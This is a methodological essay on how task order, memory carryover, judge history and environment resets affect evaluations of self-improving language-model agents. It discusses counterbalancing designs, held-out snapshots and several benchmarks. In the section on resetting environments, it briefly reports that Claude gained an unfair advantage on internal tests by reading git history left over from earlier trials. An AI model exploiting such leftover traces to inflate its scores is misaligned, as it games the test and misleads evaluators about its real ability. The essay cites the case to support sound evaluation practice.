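The *Bayesian-Agent* study, whose system revises saved skills according to their record of success, includes a small reordering test. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three benchmarks, then repeated the runs with the same tasks in a different order, starting each time with no saved skills. In both orders, the agent solved all 20 tasks on SOP-Bench, which tests multi-step industrial procedures, and all 20 on Lifelong AgentBench. On RealFin-Bench, a set of 40 financial tasks, it solved 28 in the original order and 27 in the new one.

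The agent solved one fewer of the 80 tasks after reordering, but the score had little room to fall. Without the skill system, the same agent solved 19, 19 and 25 tasks on the three benchmarks, so the skills had added only five successes in total. Even if the new order had eliminated all the benefit of learning, the agent would have lost just those five. Losing one of five is consistent with either no order effect or a substantial one. Each order was run only once, so the lost task could equally be due to chance. *Bayesian-Agent* cautions that learning from scratch can depend on order when evidence is scarce.

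Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, tested the effect of task order in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as cleaning a cloth and putting it on a counter. Their agent asks a second copy of the model for advice when it is unsure of its next step. After every ten successes, the researchers fine-tune the agent's weights on the actions from its successful episodes. Over 134 episodes, the agent succeeded 78.3% of the time in the default order and 78.7% and 78.2% in two shuffled orders. The researchers summarise the three results as 78.3% plus or minus 0.3.

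One episode is worth about 0.7 points, so the three results differ by at most one episode. This is unusually close, because two single runs would typically differ by about four points if each episode had an independent 78% chance of success. The figures may be averages over several runs, or the agent may behave almost the same way every time.

Here too, learning accounts for only a small part of the score. With the adviser but no fine-tuning, the agent succeeded on 72.3% of the episodes, so fine-tuning added about 6 points. An order that removed a third of that benefit would lower the agent's score by only 2 points.

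The steady average also doesn't explain why the agent's success rate rose during the run. In the main results, it went from 71% early on to 75% in the middle and 83% at the end, which Park and colleagues attribute to learning. Easier chores towards the end could produce the same rise, and the overall average would still be the same in any order. The progress curves from the shuffled runs would help settle this, but the study reports only their averages.

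### Why the studies may disagree

Both of the reassuring studies tested agents whose learning had added little to their scores, and scores on two of the three *Bayesian-Agent* benchmarks were at the ceiling. That limits how much a worse order could lower the scores, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because an agent can lose more than it has gained if its lessons start to do harm. ReasoningBank had gained only 1.5 points on WebArena, and its score still fell well below the baseline when the tasks were shuffled.

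Differences in how agents store experience may matter more. Each time Park and colleagues update their agent, they go back to the original model and train it on everything the agent has collected so far. Two runs that collect the same successes in a different order will end up with similar weights. They chose this method to stop errors from compounding across updates. A text memory is not reset in this way. ReasoningBank's old lessons influence what the agent does next, and that determines which lessons it writes.

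How similar the tasks are probably matters too. On RealFin-Bench, agents often fail because they don't create the required output file. *Bayesian-Agent* adds a warning to its instructions after the same failure occurs twice. If a quarter of the tasks fail this way and their order is random, the agent has about a three-in-four chance of seeing two such failures in its first ten tasks. When many tasks offer the same lesson, an agent will learn it early in almost any order. But if only one task in 800 offers it and that task comes last, the agent has no tasks left on which to use the lesson.

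Similar tasks may also explain why keeping past successes helped Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent in every order they tried. Their 21 app tasks consist of three versions of each of seven templates, so in any order, 14 tasks come after another version of the same template. Shuffling changes which version comes first, but not how many chances the agent has to reuse a solution.

The memories an agent keeps can also make it more sensitive to order. In the same study, a rule that also stored failed attempts did harm in one order of the app tasks. No study has yet run the same memory system on both very similar and very varied tasks in many orders, so these explanations are still guesses.

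Order effects also occur outside agents. Ye and colleagues connect their findings to earlier work on unstable results from fine-tuning and from examples in a prompt, including studies of the order of the training data and of the examples. Order could affect an agent with a text memory in two ways, since the order of its tasks affects what it writes down and may also affect how those notes are arranged in its context.

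### When the judge remembers earlier answers

Order can also affect the scoring. Many evaluations use a language model to judge an agent's answers, and some send all the answers through one conversation to save money. The judge can then see its earlier verdicts, so it carries experience from task to task like a stateful agent.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier questions and answers in a conversation affect a model's yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals. Each of 12 models judged 63 items, both in fresh conversations and after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common verdict differed from its verdict in a fresh conversation. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model was already unsure.

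The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit describes the average shift as one towards "no". But for conversations with mostly negative answers, the paper's formula subtracts the share of "no" verdicts in a fresh conversation from the share in those conversations. The average result is negative, so the models answered "no" less often than in a fresh conversation. In one example, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time in a fresh conversation, then accepted them every time after ten mostly negative turns.

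The order of the history made little difference. For GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, five negative answers in a conversation of 50 had about the same effect whether they came at the start, came at the end or were spread throughout. By contrast, Wang and colleagues, whom Temkit cites, found that swapping two candidate answers can change a judge's win rates by up to 75%. A model may be much more sensitive to the order of the options in front of it than to the order of its past verdicts.

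In a further experiment, three small models each judged 21 items in a single conversation, so their own earlier verdicts formed the history. In a fixed order of seven clearly good items, then seven ambiguous ones, then seven clearly bad ones, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. Temkit's main text attributes this rise to the models' growing record of their own answers. When the three kinds of item were mixed, there was no significant trend.

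But a judge with no memory would also say "no" more often as the items got worse, and the clearly bad items begin exactly where the share of "no" answers reaches 100%. Temkit acknowledges in an appendix that position and item type are confounded in the fixed order, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. An easy-to-hard benchmark has the same problem, except that its sorting produces a falling curve instead of a rising one.

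The verdicts in the fixed-order conversation barely differed, on average, from those in fresh conversations. This suggests that much of the rise came from the items themselves, although opposite biases at the start and end of the conversation could also have cancelled out. Comparing each item's verdict at its position with its verdict in a fresh conversation would distinguish between these explanations.

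Mixing the items removed the trend, but the conversation history still influenced the verdicts, which differed significantly on average from those in fresh conversations. An evaluator who balances the order of the answers can therefore stop the judge from favouring one end of the run, but may still get different scores than a fresh judge would give. Temkit recommends a new conversation for every item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

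## How to randomise and counterbalance the order of tasks

Ten tasks have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and an evaluator can usually afford only a handful of runs. If most of those runs put the hard tasks late, averaging the results won't remove the effect of difficulty. Several standard designs make a small set of orders more balanced, but their costs vary widely.

### Shuffled, reversed and blocked schedules

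The simplest design uses a new random order of tasks for each run. *EASE* (2026), a study of agents that build up a library of skills, uses six random orders of the same 120 household tasks, and the agent starts each one with an empty library. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) uses five shuffled orders to test an agent's memory on coding problems. Shuffling works with any number of runs, and the average score is an unbiased estimate of the average over all possible orders. With few runs, though, some tasks will be spread unevenly between early and late positions. Each task has a 1 in 64 chance of landing in the second half of all six orders, so on average about two of the 120 tasks will never appear in the first half.

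Running a schedule forwards and then backwards gives a more exact balance with only two runs. With 40 tasks, the first ten tasks of one run are the last ten of the other, so across both runs the first ten positions and the last ten contain the same 20 tasks. Higher scores in the last ten positions therefore can't be due to easier tasks. The middle positions contain other tasks, so comparing the start of the curve with its middle is still unfair.

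*Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried‐Larsen and Schmid, 2026) describes the same method in trials on a single person. Someone who tries walking (A) and interval training (B) in the order AABB may do better on B only because it came later. In the order ABBA, the two activities come at the same average time.

Reversing a schedule is also an easy way to test whether order matters. Lin and colleagues kept the same five learning episodes and changed only their order. SkillOpt performed best in the original order but did poorly in the reversed one, where SkillBoost performed best. A third method won in another order. SkillOpt also accepted four edits to its saved skills in the original order, three in the reversed order and two in the other. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers fixed the random seeds, but a new order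 gives the model different text to work from, so its random choices can still turn out differently.

Randomising within blocks prevents a shuffle from putting most of the hard tasks early or late in the run by chance. An evaluator could divide 40 tasks into ten blocks of four, each with one easy task, two medium ones and one hard one, and shuffle only within the blocks. Every stretch of the run then has nearly the same difficulty. Someone has to rate the tasks' difficulty first, for example from the scores of a stateless agent.

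Clinical trial guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends blocks short enough to limit imbalance but long enough that staff can't predict the next treatment. Similarly, an agent that keeps notes might work out that every fourth question completes a set, and guess what kind of question is coming. The FDA's remedy of varying the block length at random would work here too.

### Latin squares and Williams squares

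A Latin square is a set of orders in which each task occupies each position exactly once. Four tasks have 24 possible orders, but a Latin square uses only four. The easiest way to make one is to move the first task to the end each time: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC.

Researchers who choose a few orders by hand often miss this balance. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports training on mathematics, science and code in three orders: maths–science–code, code–science–maths and science–code–maths. The new method had the best final average in all three, which is good evidence that it ranks first. But maths comes last twice and science never does, so science never benefits from being the most recent subject. Replacing the second order with code–maths–science would have made a Latin square without adding a fourth order.

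In the rotating square, B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders and never immediately after C. If A happens to reveal the answer to B, B will look easier than it is. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, solved this problem with squares in which every task also immediately follows every other task equally often. The paper shows that an even number of tasks needs only as many orders as there are tasks.

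In the square for four tasks, A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3. The first row zigzags between the low and high numbers: 0, 1, 3, 2, or ABDC. Each further row adds 1 to every number in the row above, with 4 becoming 0. This gives BCAD, CDBA and DACB.

The table shows the square with invented scores. A fresh agent solves task A 80% of the time, B 60%, C 40% and D 20%, and each task the agent has finished raises its success rate by 5 percentage points.

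| Run | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 80% | B: 65% | D: 30% | C: 55% |
| 2 | B: 60% | C: 45% | A: 90% | D: 35% |
| 3 | C: 40% | D: 25% | B: 70% | A: 95% |
| 4 | D: 20% | A: 85% | C: 50% | B: 75% |
| Average | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |

Every column contains all four tasks, so each task occupies each position once. Each of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours also occurs once: AB, BD and DC in the first run, BC, CA and AD in the second, CD, DB and BA in the third, and DA, AC and CB in the fourth. In the first run alone, performance appears to decline from 80% to 55%, but averaging each column recovers the gain of 5 points per task. As with any shuffling, drift that starts with each run would produce the same rise.

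The zigzag works because its steps from one number to the next are 1, 2 and 3 (counting around the circle of four), each exactly once. Adding the same number to a whole row leaves its steps unchanged, so across all the rows each step occurs once from every task. With five tasks, the zigzag is 0, 1, 4, 2, 3, and its steps are 1, 3, 3 and 1. Steps of 2 and 4 never occur. Adding a reversed copy of each row supplies them, so an odd number of tasks needs twice as many sequences. Five tasks need ten sequences, in which each task directly follows every other task twice. The function described in R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* generates these designs.

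Programmers use a related design to find software tests whose results depend on which tests ran before them. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) describes Tuscan squares, which cover every pair of tests at least once, and a way to use fewer runs by prioritising pairs that share a variable. An evaluator could similarly concentrate on pairs of tasks that use the same files or web pages.

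For a long series, complete squares are expensive:

| Design for 40 tasks | Fewest runs | Exact balance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shuffles | 1 | None in any one set of runs |
| Schedule and its reverse | 2 | Average position of each task |
| Shuffling within rated blocks | 1 | Mix of difficulties in each block |
| Latin square | 40 | Each task in each position |
| Williams square | 40 | Each task in each position, and all pairs of neighbours |
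| Williams square of four groups of ten tasks | 4 | Each group in each quarter, and all pairs of neighbouring groups |

The last design is usually the best compromise. The evaluator treats each group of ten tasks as one letter in the square and reshuffles the tasks within each group for every run. Adding one task to the series would increase the number of runs needed for the full Williams square from 40 to 82, but would hardly affect the grouped design.

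### Carryover in medicine and in agents

These squares come from crossover experiments, in which each patient receives several treatments in turn so that researchers can compare them. If drug A is still active when the patient starts drug B, the measurements for B include part of A's effect. The FDA calls this carryover the chief difficulty of crossover trials. Its main remedy is a washout, a gap between treatments long enough for the first drug's effect to disappear completely. When stopping treatment would harm patients, researchers can instead ignore or give less weight to the first measurements after each switch, as Konigorski and colleagues explain.

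In an evaluation of learning, tasks take the place of drugs and the agent that of the patient. What the agent carries from one task to the next is its learning, so the evaluator wants to measure the effect that the medical researcher removes. A washout between tasks would make a stateful run stateless, so it is useful for the baseline but would destroy the effect in the main run.

*Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments in which programmers tried different tools or methods in different orders. A washout is often impossible in such studies because people would have to unlearn the first method. Researchers can include carryover in the statistical model instead, but they did so in only about 3% of cases, even though all the papers cited guidelines that explain how.

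Balancing only the immediately preceding task also makes more sense for drugs, whose effects fade, than for agents. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains that researchers usually ignore carryover from earlier treatments because it tends to be negligible if the latest treatment's carryover is negligible, and because designs that balance it are cumbersome. An agent, however, can still have a note from task 1 in its context, word for word, at task 40.

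A Williams square can miss the harm in the earlier example of prices in cents, where an agent that writes down "dollars" on task B keeps trusting that note after task A and then does worse on task C. Detecting this harm requires a run in which B comes before A and A comes before C, and none of the square's four orders does this. Each task comes somewhere before each other task in two of the four runs, but the square can't cover every combination of earlier tasks.

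Williams also gives designs that balance all the preceding treatments. For $n$ tasks, where $n$ is a prime or a power of a prime, they need $n(n-1)$ sequences. Four tasks would take 12 runs, half of all the possible orders, and 41 tasks would take 1,640. Even these designs assume that the effects of earlier tasks add up, so that seeing A helps by the same amount whether or not the agent has already written "dollars". No design with a practical number of runs removes that assumption for a long series. Random orders at least don't systematically exclude any combination, which is a good reason to shuffle within the groups of a grouped square.

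### Resetting the agent and its environment

Unlike a doctor, an evaluator can delete everything the subject has kept. Restoring an agent's original notes, files and weights removes all carryover from earlier tasks (a perfect washout), but only if the environment is reset too. Anthropic found that Claude, despite starting each trial fresh, gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the git history (a record of code changes) left over from previous trials.

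In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) show how such a leak can survive a reset. They replayed fixed tool calls without a model, so the agent's behaviour couldn't vary. In each pair of runs, the first sent a write to a local service and ended once the service acknowledged it. The second run began with fresh task files but used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, the service applied the write after a delay of 25 milliseconds or more, and the write changed the second run's score. The other 50 pairs had no delay, and the second run's set-up overwrote the value. When the researchers waited for the write to finish, restored the service and checked it, the first run never affected the second.

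Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays into the experiment, so the 150 pairs show how the leak works but don't measure how common it is. The leak is still a real risk for agents that send emails, start long computations or edit websites. Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent evaluations. For eight, the documentation clearly explained what was reset or deliberately kept, but for six it did not cover what happened to unfinished operations.

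*AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents, makes the reset a required part of every environment. The reset may restore a saved copy of the files, clear temporary folders or restart services. Under strict isolation, the run stops if the set-up fails. In a stateful run, the evaluator has to decide which changes left by earlier tasks count as experience. Usually the agent's notes should stay, and the website it has edited should return to its starting state before the next task. Otherwise, a changed answer key or a full shopping basket could look like harmful learning.

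### A precedent from computer performance tests

Engineers who measure computer speed face the same problem on a much larger scale. One program can change the speed of the next by leaving data in a cache, heating the processor or rearranging a disk. *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement* (Duplyakin, Ramesh et al., 2023) examined 56 papers from leading conferences and found that only four stated the order of their tests. None of the papers' published code ran the tests in random order.

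The researchers then collected nearly 2.3 million measurements on more than 1,700 servers over nine months. Before each run, they reinstalled the operating system, restarted the machine, and chose at random between a fixed test order and a newly shuffled one. In 72% of the 1,880 combinations of test and server type they compared, the 95% confidence intervals for the median speed in fixed and random order did not overlap. The share was 81% for memory tests and 56% for processor tests. The average difference between the orders was 7% to 8%, and some differences were 50% or more.

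The 72% doesn't mean that 72% of published comparisons would reverse, because if order slows two competing systems equally, the faster one still wins. Many of the 1,880 combinations are also closely related, such as the same memory test in two modes. Still, these are simple programs that keep no notes and aren't designed to learn, and every run started on a clean machine, so it would be optimistic to assume that a language-model agent is less sensitive to order.

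Duplyakin and colleagues turned their method into a tool called OrderSage. The user supplies a list of commands, one for each test. OrderSage runs the whole list repeatedly, half the time in a fixed order and half in a fresh random order. It mixes the two kinds of run over time so that a gradual change in the machine affects both. Between runs it resets the machine, by rebooting it unless the user specifies another method. For each test, it then compares the two sets of results with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses only their ranks, and it sets a stricter significance threshold the more tests there are. Finally, it checks whether the confidence intervals for the medians overlap.

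In one trial of the tool, the researchers ran three speed tests of the caching program memcached 50 times in each kind of order. They expected the tests to use mostly separate data, yet the median speed of one changed by 5%. In another trial, a new file system's median speed on one test fell by 17% in random order, but the system was still more than twice as fast as its competitor. The 17% fall is less certain because it rests on ten runs in each kind of order, and its p-value of 0.028 would not pass the stricter threshold for 20 tests.

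An agent evaluator can copy most of this procedure, but not the test-by-test statistics. With 40 tasks, the significance threshold for each would be 0.05/40, or 0.00125. With six fixed and six random runs, the exact p-value would be 0.0022 even if every random run scored below every fixed one, so no task could pass. With so few runs, it is better to compare one average score per run.

### Tasks that depend on one another

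Some schedules can't be shuffled freely because later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones, or because one task can spoil another. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes software that runs several web benchmarks. For WebArena and VisualWebArena, the software includes a graph of which tasks should come before others, and it restores the websites between agents. A free shuffle ignores this graph, so it could lower the score of even an agent with no memory unless the evaluator restores the websites before every task. This possibility adds to the doubts about the drop that Ye and colleagues found on WebArena.

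When a project has stages, the evaluator can vary the order of the tasks within each stage. For example, an agent might have to design a database, then fix ten independent bugs, then write ten reports. The bugs can come in any order, and so can the reports. This balances positions within a stage but not between stages, so a higher score on the reports than on the bugs could still mean that the reports are easier.

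Starting copies of the agent at different stages solves that problem if the evaluator prepares the inputs. One copy starts with the database, another with the bugs and a third with the reports, so they reach the reports with two, one and no stages of experience, respectively. All three should receive the same prepared files when they reach the reports, even the copy that has built its own, as in the ladders of *Continual Learning Exam*.

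A project may also contain two parallel chains, say three steps to build a payment system and three to build a search page. Putting payments first in one run and search first in another moves every step three positions while keeping each chain in order. There are 20 valid ways to interleave the two chains, and an evaluator may want to sample from them at random. Picking randomly among the steps that are ready is easy, but it doesn't make all 20 orders equally likely. It completes one chain before starting the other in a quarter of runs, although only two of the 20 orders do that. Shuffling all six steps and discarding invalid orders makes the valid ones equally likely.

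### Held-out orders

Developers usually try many versions of a memory system before they publish one. If they test them all on the same task order, they will tend to choose a version that happens to suit that order. Suppose ten versions all average 50% over many orders, but their scores on any single order typically differ from 50% by 4 points. The version that scores highest on the developers' order will get about 56% on it, but only about 50% on a new order.

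Held-out orders prevent this. The developers draw, for example, ten schedules before they start and tune the system on only four of them. Once they have fixed every prompt and setting, they run the system on the other six and report only those scores. In Lin and colleagues' study, someone who had chosen a method on the original order would have picked SkillOpt, and testing on the reversed order would have exposed the mistake.

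Held-out orders contain the same tasks as the tuning orders, so checking whether a system has been fitted too closely to those tasks requires held-out tasks. The orders should also resemble the ones the agent will meet in use.

Publishing the schedules lets others check that they are balanced. Under the medical standard in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, researchers should state the number and composition of the sequences, how many groups received each one, the length of any washout and the potential for carryover. An agent study could meet this standard with a short file of task numbers.

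### Dividing 12 runs between new orders and repeats

*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) explains that most of its experiments use a single order because every additional order means rerunning the whole process, including the tests of the memory along the way. That is a fair argument against more runs, but a run in a new order takes no more compute than a repeat of the old one. Anyone who already repeats the default order three times could run three different orders instead.

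Suppose an evaluator can afford 12 stateful runs and uses $m$ orders with $r$ repeats of each. If the true averages for different orders vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_o$, and repeats of the same order vary by $\sigma_r$, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_o^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{mr}}$$

The total $mr$ is 12 in every plan, so the second term stays the same, and the first term shrinks only if we use more orders. The table assumes that $\sigma_o$ is 4 points and $\sigma_r$ is 3 points.

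| Plan | Standard error | Can it separate order effects from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 orders, once each | 1.4 points | No |
| 8 orders, four of them twice | 1.7 points | Roughly |
| 6 orders, twice each | 1.8 points | Yes, but imprecisely |
| 4 orders, three times each | 2.2 points | Yes, but with few orders |
| 1 order, 12 times | 4.1 points | No |

Running the default order twelve times is the most misleading plan. The runs would agree closely, and the evaluator would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points. That figure is correct for the default order, but the standard error for a claim about other orders is more than four times as large.

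An evaluator who only wants the average should use 12 different orders. The scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points, but the evaluator couldn't tell how much of that came from order and how much from chance. Running six orders twice each makes it possible to separate the two, because differences between runs of the same order come from chance alone, and any extra variation between the pairs comes from order.

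Konigorski and colleagues give a similar rule for dividing a medical budget, which is to recruit more people if people differ a lot from one another and to measure each person for longer if each person's results vary more. There is less reason to repeat runs with agents, because a repeat costs as much as a new order, whereas measuring a patient again is usually cheaper than recruiting another. Repeats are therefore worth running only to measure the size of the order effect, and a few are enough for a first estimate. If the 12 runs compare two memory systems, both should get the same six orders.

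## Testing saved states of the agent on held-out tasks

Even a well-balanced set of schedules leaves experience and elapsed time rising together within each run. An evaluator can separate them by saving copies of the agent along the way and testing all the copies later, on the same tasks and in the same period. For a series of 40 tasks, it works like this:

1. Set aside some held-out tasks, say 50, before the run starts.
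2. Save the agent's whole state before the first task and again after tasks 10, 20 and 40. This includes its notes, its files, any database it has edited and any weights it has changed.
3. After the run, load a new copy of a snapshot for every attempt at a held-out task, with learning switched off, and delete the copy afterwards.
4. Mix the four snapshots' attempts in random order within one test period.
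5. Do the same for several runs with different task orders.

Every attempt starts from a new copy, so the agent can't use what it learned from one held-out task on the next. Because the attempts run in random order, a model update by the provider halfway through the test period would affect all four snapshots about equally, instead of only the last one tested.

All the snapshots get the same tasks and the same number of tries, so easier tasks or extra attempts can't explain a difference between them, but other factors could. The snapshot from task 40 usually contains more text than the one from task 10, and extra text alone can lower scores, an effect the earlier comparisons with irrelevant notes were designed to detect. Snapshots from one run also share a history, so one lucky early lesson can affect all the later ones. If the provider replaced the model at task 25, the new model wrote the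 later notes, even though the same model now reads all of them.

### When the run improves by 20 points and the snapshots by 6

Suppose an agent solves 40% of the first ten tasks in its run and 60% of the last ten. Its snapshots do less well on the held-out tasks:

| Tasks finished when saved | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the held-out tasks | 45% | 49% | 50% | 51% |

Experience may help more with the tasks in the run than with the held-out ones, so learning may account for more than 6 points of the 20-point rise. To check, the evaluator can save another snapshot after task 30 and have it attempt tasks 31–40 alongside the fresh snapshot. If the fresh snapshot scores 52% and the experienced one 59%, experience adds about 7 points on those tasks, and most of the rise during the run came from something else, such as easier tasks or a better model.

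The 6-point difference may also be luck. If each snapshot attempts the 50 tasks once, with an even chance of solving each, the standard error of the difference between two snapshots is 10 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 25 attempts at each task, or 1,250 per snapshot.

*ManimAgent* (2026), which presents an agent that makes educational visuals, uses this design for its headline result. It freezes the agent's memory at 0, 50, 100 and 200 records and gives each version the same test tasks to control for their order. This doesn't control for the order of the 39 tasks over which the agent built up its memory, and another order might have left it with different records.

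### What counts as held out

A test task can be new to the agent in different ways, and each kind measures something different. These examples use the database of product reviews from the first section:

| Test task | Example | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat from the run | Question 12 again | Recall of that question or its solution |
| An unseen task in the same environment | A new question about the same reviews | Reuse of the table layout and units |
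| A task in a new environment | A question about a hospital's records | General skill at exploring databases |

An agent can do well on held-out tasks similar to the ones it learned from and badly on tasks where conditions have changed. Lin and colleagues saved their trading agents before the first of five learning episodes and after each one. After the fifth, agents using the SkillBoost method beat an agent that stores nothing by 1.60 on held-out episodes similar to the ones they had learned from. The lead shrank to 0.54 when the researchers changed how the market data appeared or which opponents were trading. With the same changes, agents using another method, SkillOpt, went from 0.76 ahead of the agent that stores nothing to 0.27 behind it.

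Improvement on repeated tasks may not carry over to new ones. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only tasks that the same model had already failed three times. The agents learned only from further failures, without being told what had gone wrong. After each update, the researchers had the agent retry the tasks the update was based on. They also tested successive snapshots on a fixed set of unseen tasks with updates switched off. The agents solved some of the tasks they had previously failed, but their scores on unseen tasks mostly rose little or fell. Extending the series to 800 household tasks didn't change this.

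Some of those recoveries would have happened anyway. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail its first three attempts about half the time, and its fourth will still have a 20% chance of success. A recovery rate therefore needs to be compared with the success rate of retries by a copy that has no experience. The researchers ran that comparison in a follow-up with five combinations of model, memory system and environment. They also tested agents that kept only the lessons people had checked and found correct. These lessons modestly improved retries in all five combinations, but in four of them, agents with the lessons did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no experience. Even correct lessons tended to be tied to the steps of the original task.

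Agents that learned from successes improved more on unseen tasks. However, those successes came from tasks the model had already solved in all three attempts, so the agents differed in both the tasks they practised on and the outcomes they learned from.

Testing for forgetting requires running the same test on snapshots of the agent from before and after it learns something else. Lin and colleagues let an agent learn from two episodes of one kind and three of other kinds, then measured how far its score on the first kind had dropped. They counted a rise as zero, so random variation can look like forgetting, because a score that varies at random will drop about half the time. To correct for this, they subtracted the same measure for an agent that stores nothing. Eight of the nine methods then appear to forget less than an agent with nothing to forget, which may only mean that their scores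 varied less. The exception was SkillOpt, whose drop exceeded the baseline's by 0.53 on average and by 5.2 in the worst tenth of cases, so the agent probably forgot little on most paths and a lot on a few.

An evaluator can use several kinds of test task at once. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) had agents learn from 80 terminal, maths and physics tasks. They tracked snapshots of the agents on 35 validation tasks and kept 55 unseen tasks of the same kinds, plus 80 in computer science and engineering, for the final test. Of three methods, only AHE, which can rewrite the software around the model as well as its prompts, improved on all three sets. Later updates also made some useful snapshots worse, so a developer might want to keep the best snapshot instead of the last. The final score for that snapshot then has to come from the final-test tasks.

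### Leaks between the run and the test

Nothing from a held-out task must reach the agent, and a snapshot must contain everything the agent has kept, but both conditions are easy to break.

Leftover files can carry information between test attempts, just as they can between runs. If all copies of the agent write to the same folder, one may save a script that solves a held-out task, and the next may find it. If the evaluator tests the snapshots in the order they were saved, the resulting rise in scores looks just like learning during the run.

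An agent may also carry lessons forward outside its official learning state, the part designed to store them. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compares fingerprints of each agent's learning state before and after its turns. Two systems, Prime Agent and Adaptive Auto-Harness, changed theirs often. A third, Hermes, never did in the available records, even though it had a way to update it. Hermes may still have carried something forward, because an agent can reuse ordinary task files or context outside its learning state. An evaluator who copied only the learning state of such an agent would save four identical snapshots and conclude that it had learned nothing. A changed learning state may also contain nothing useful, and *EvoLink-Bench* warns that an improvement during the run may not extend to unseen tasks at the end.

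A check that takes little extra work is to test the snapshot with no experience twice, at the start and end of the test period. If it does clearly better the second time, either information has leaked or the model or environment has changed. Comparing fingerprints of all the agent's files before and after each attempt can help tell which.

Developers who check the held-out scores every week can end up fitting the memory system to those tasks, just as they can fit it to a particular task order. They therefore need a final set of tasks that nobody has used for tuning.

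### Two benchmarks that test stored experience

Few benchmarks for learning agents follow the whole design, but two test a stored state that no longer changes.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks across 20 kinds of work, such as filling in court forms and analysing earthquake data. A model sees one example of each kind and writes a skill, a document of instructions. The skill stays fixed while a single agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses it on every task of that kind. The agent solved 10.2% of the tasks without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. With model-written skills, it solved between 27% and 31% on average, depending on the method.

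The designers kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with a human-written one, so the gap between 10% and 75% is wider than it would be for ordinary work. The learned skills worked about as well on unseen tasks as on the original example, which rules out simple memorisation. But the unseen tasks differ from the example mainly in data, numbers or wording, so they test reuse of a procedure and don't show whether a skill for court forms would help with an unrelated subject such as earthquakes.

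Zhong and colleagues also tracked skills over four rounds of revision on the office tasks. When the model revised its skills by reviewing its own attempts, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When it could question a teacher after each failure, accuracy kept rising. The teacher had access to the human-written skills, so this improvement shows that a model can absorb expert hints, not that it can learn from experience alone. In another test, accuracy on the office tasks was 57% with a skill written from one example and 28% with one written from five. More experience may have produced vaguer instructions, but there were only 17 office tasks of three kinds, so a single poor skill could account for much of the difference.

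*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) presents MemoryAgentBench, which tests how well an agent remembers and uses what it has read. The agent receives a long text in pieces, updates its memory after each one, and answers questions only after the last. The benchmark has 2,071 questions on texts of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens. Asking many questions about one finished memory saves a lot of money, because building the memory is the expensive part. One set has 300 questions about five long conversations.

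Some of the questions test whether the agent can sort new sentences into categories after reading labelled examples. GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, got 82% right with the examples in its context, 75% when it had to find them by keyword search and 32% with a memory system called Mem0. The model was the same each time, so the differences come from how it stored and found the examples. The comparison doesn't include an empty memory, so it doesn't show how much of the 82% came from the examples. In a version with snapshots, the agent would answer the same questions after reading none, a quarter, half and all of the text.

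Two other benchmarks fit the design less well because neither centres on giving one fixed set of held-out tasks to successive snapshots of the agent. Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025) arranged the 273 software problems in *SWE-Bench-CL*, drawn from eight projects, by date and then from easy to hard, so difficulty rises with position. Their first comparison of agents with and without memory was inconclusive because the testing software often failed and pass rates were generally below 8.5%. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied learning over a series of tasks in *LifelongAgentBench* and found that putting past attempts back into the context had limited benefit, partly because much of the material was irrelevant.

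### Fixed questions about old facts

Repeating the same questions at several points in a run can also show what an agent loses. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for this. In its main experiments, a simulated user talks to an agent over 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all. The user mentions all the tested facts, such as a library membership number, in the first eight sessions. At ten points between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers the same questions about these facts, and answering doesn't change its memory.

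The table shows how accuracy changed between session 8 and session 50 for two of the models:

| Type of memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% |
| Search over the original conversations | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% |
| Memory that the model keeps condensing | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% |

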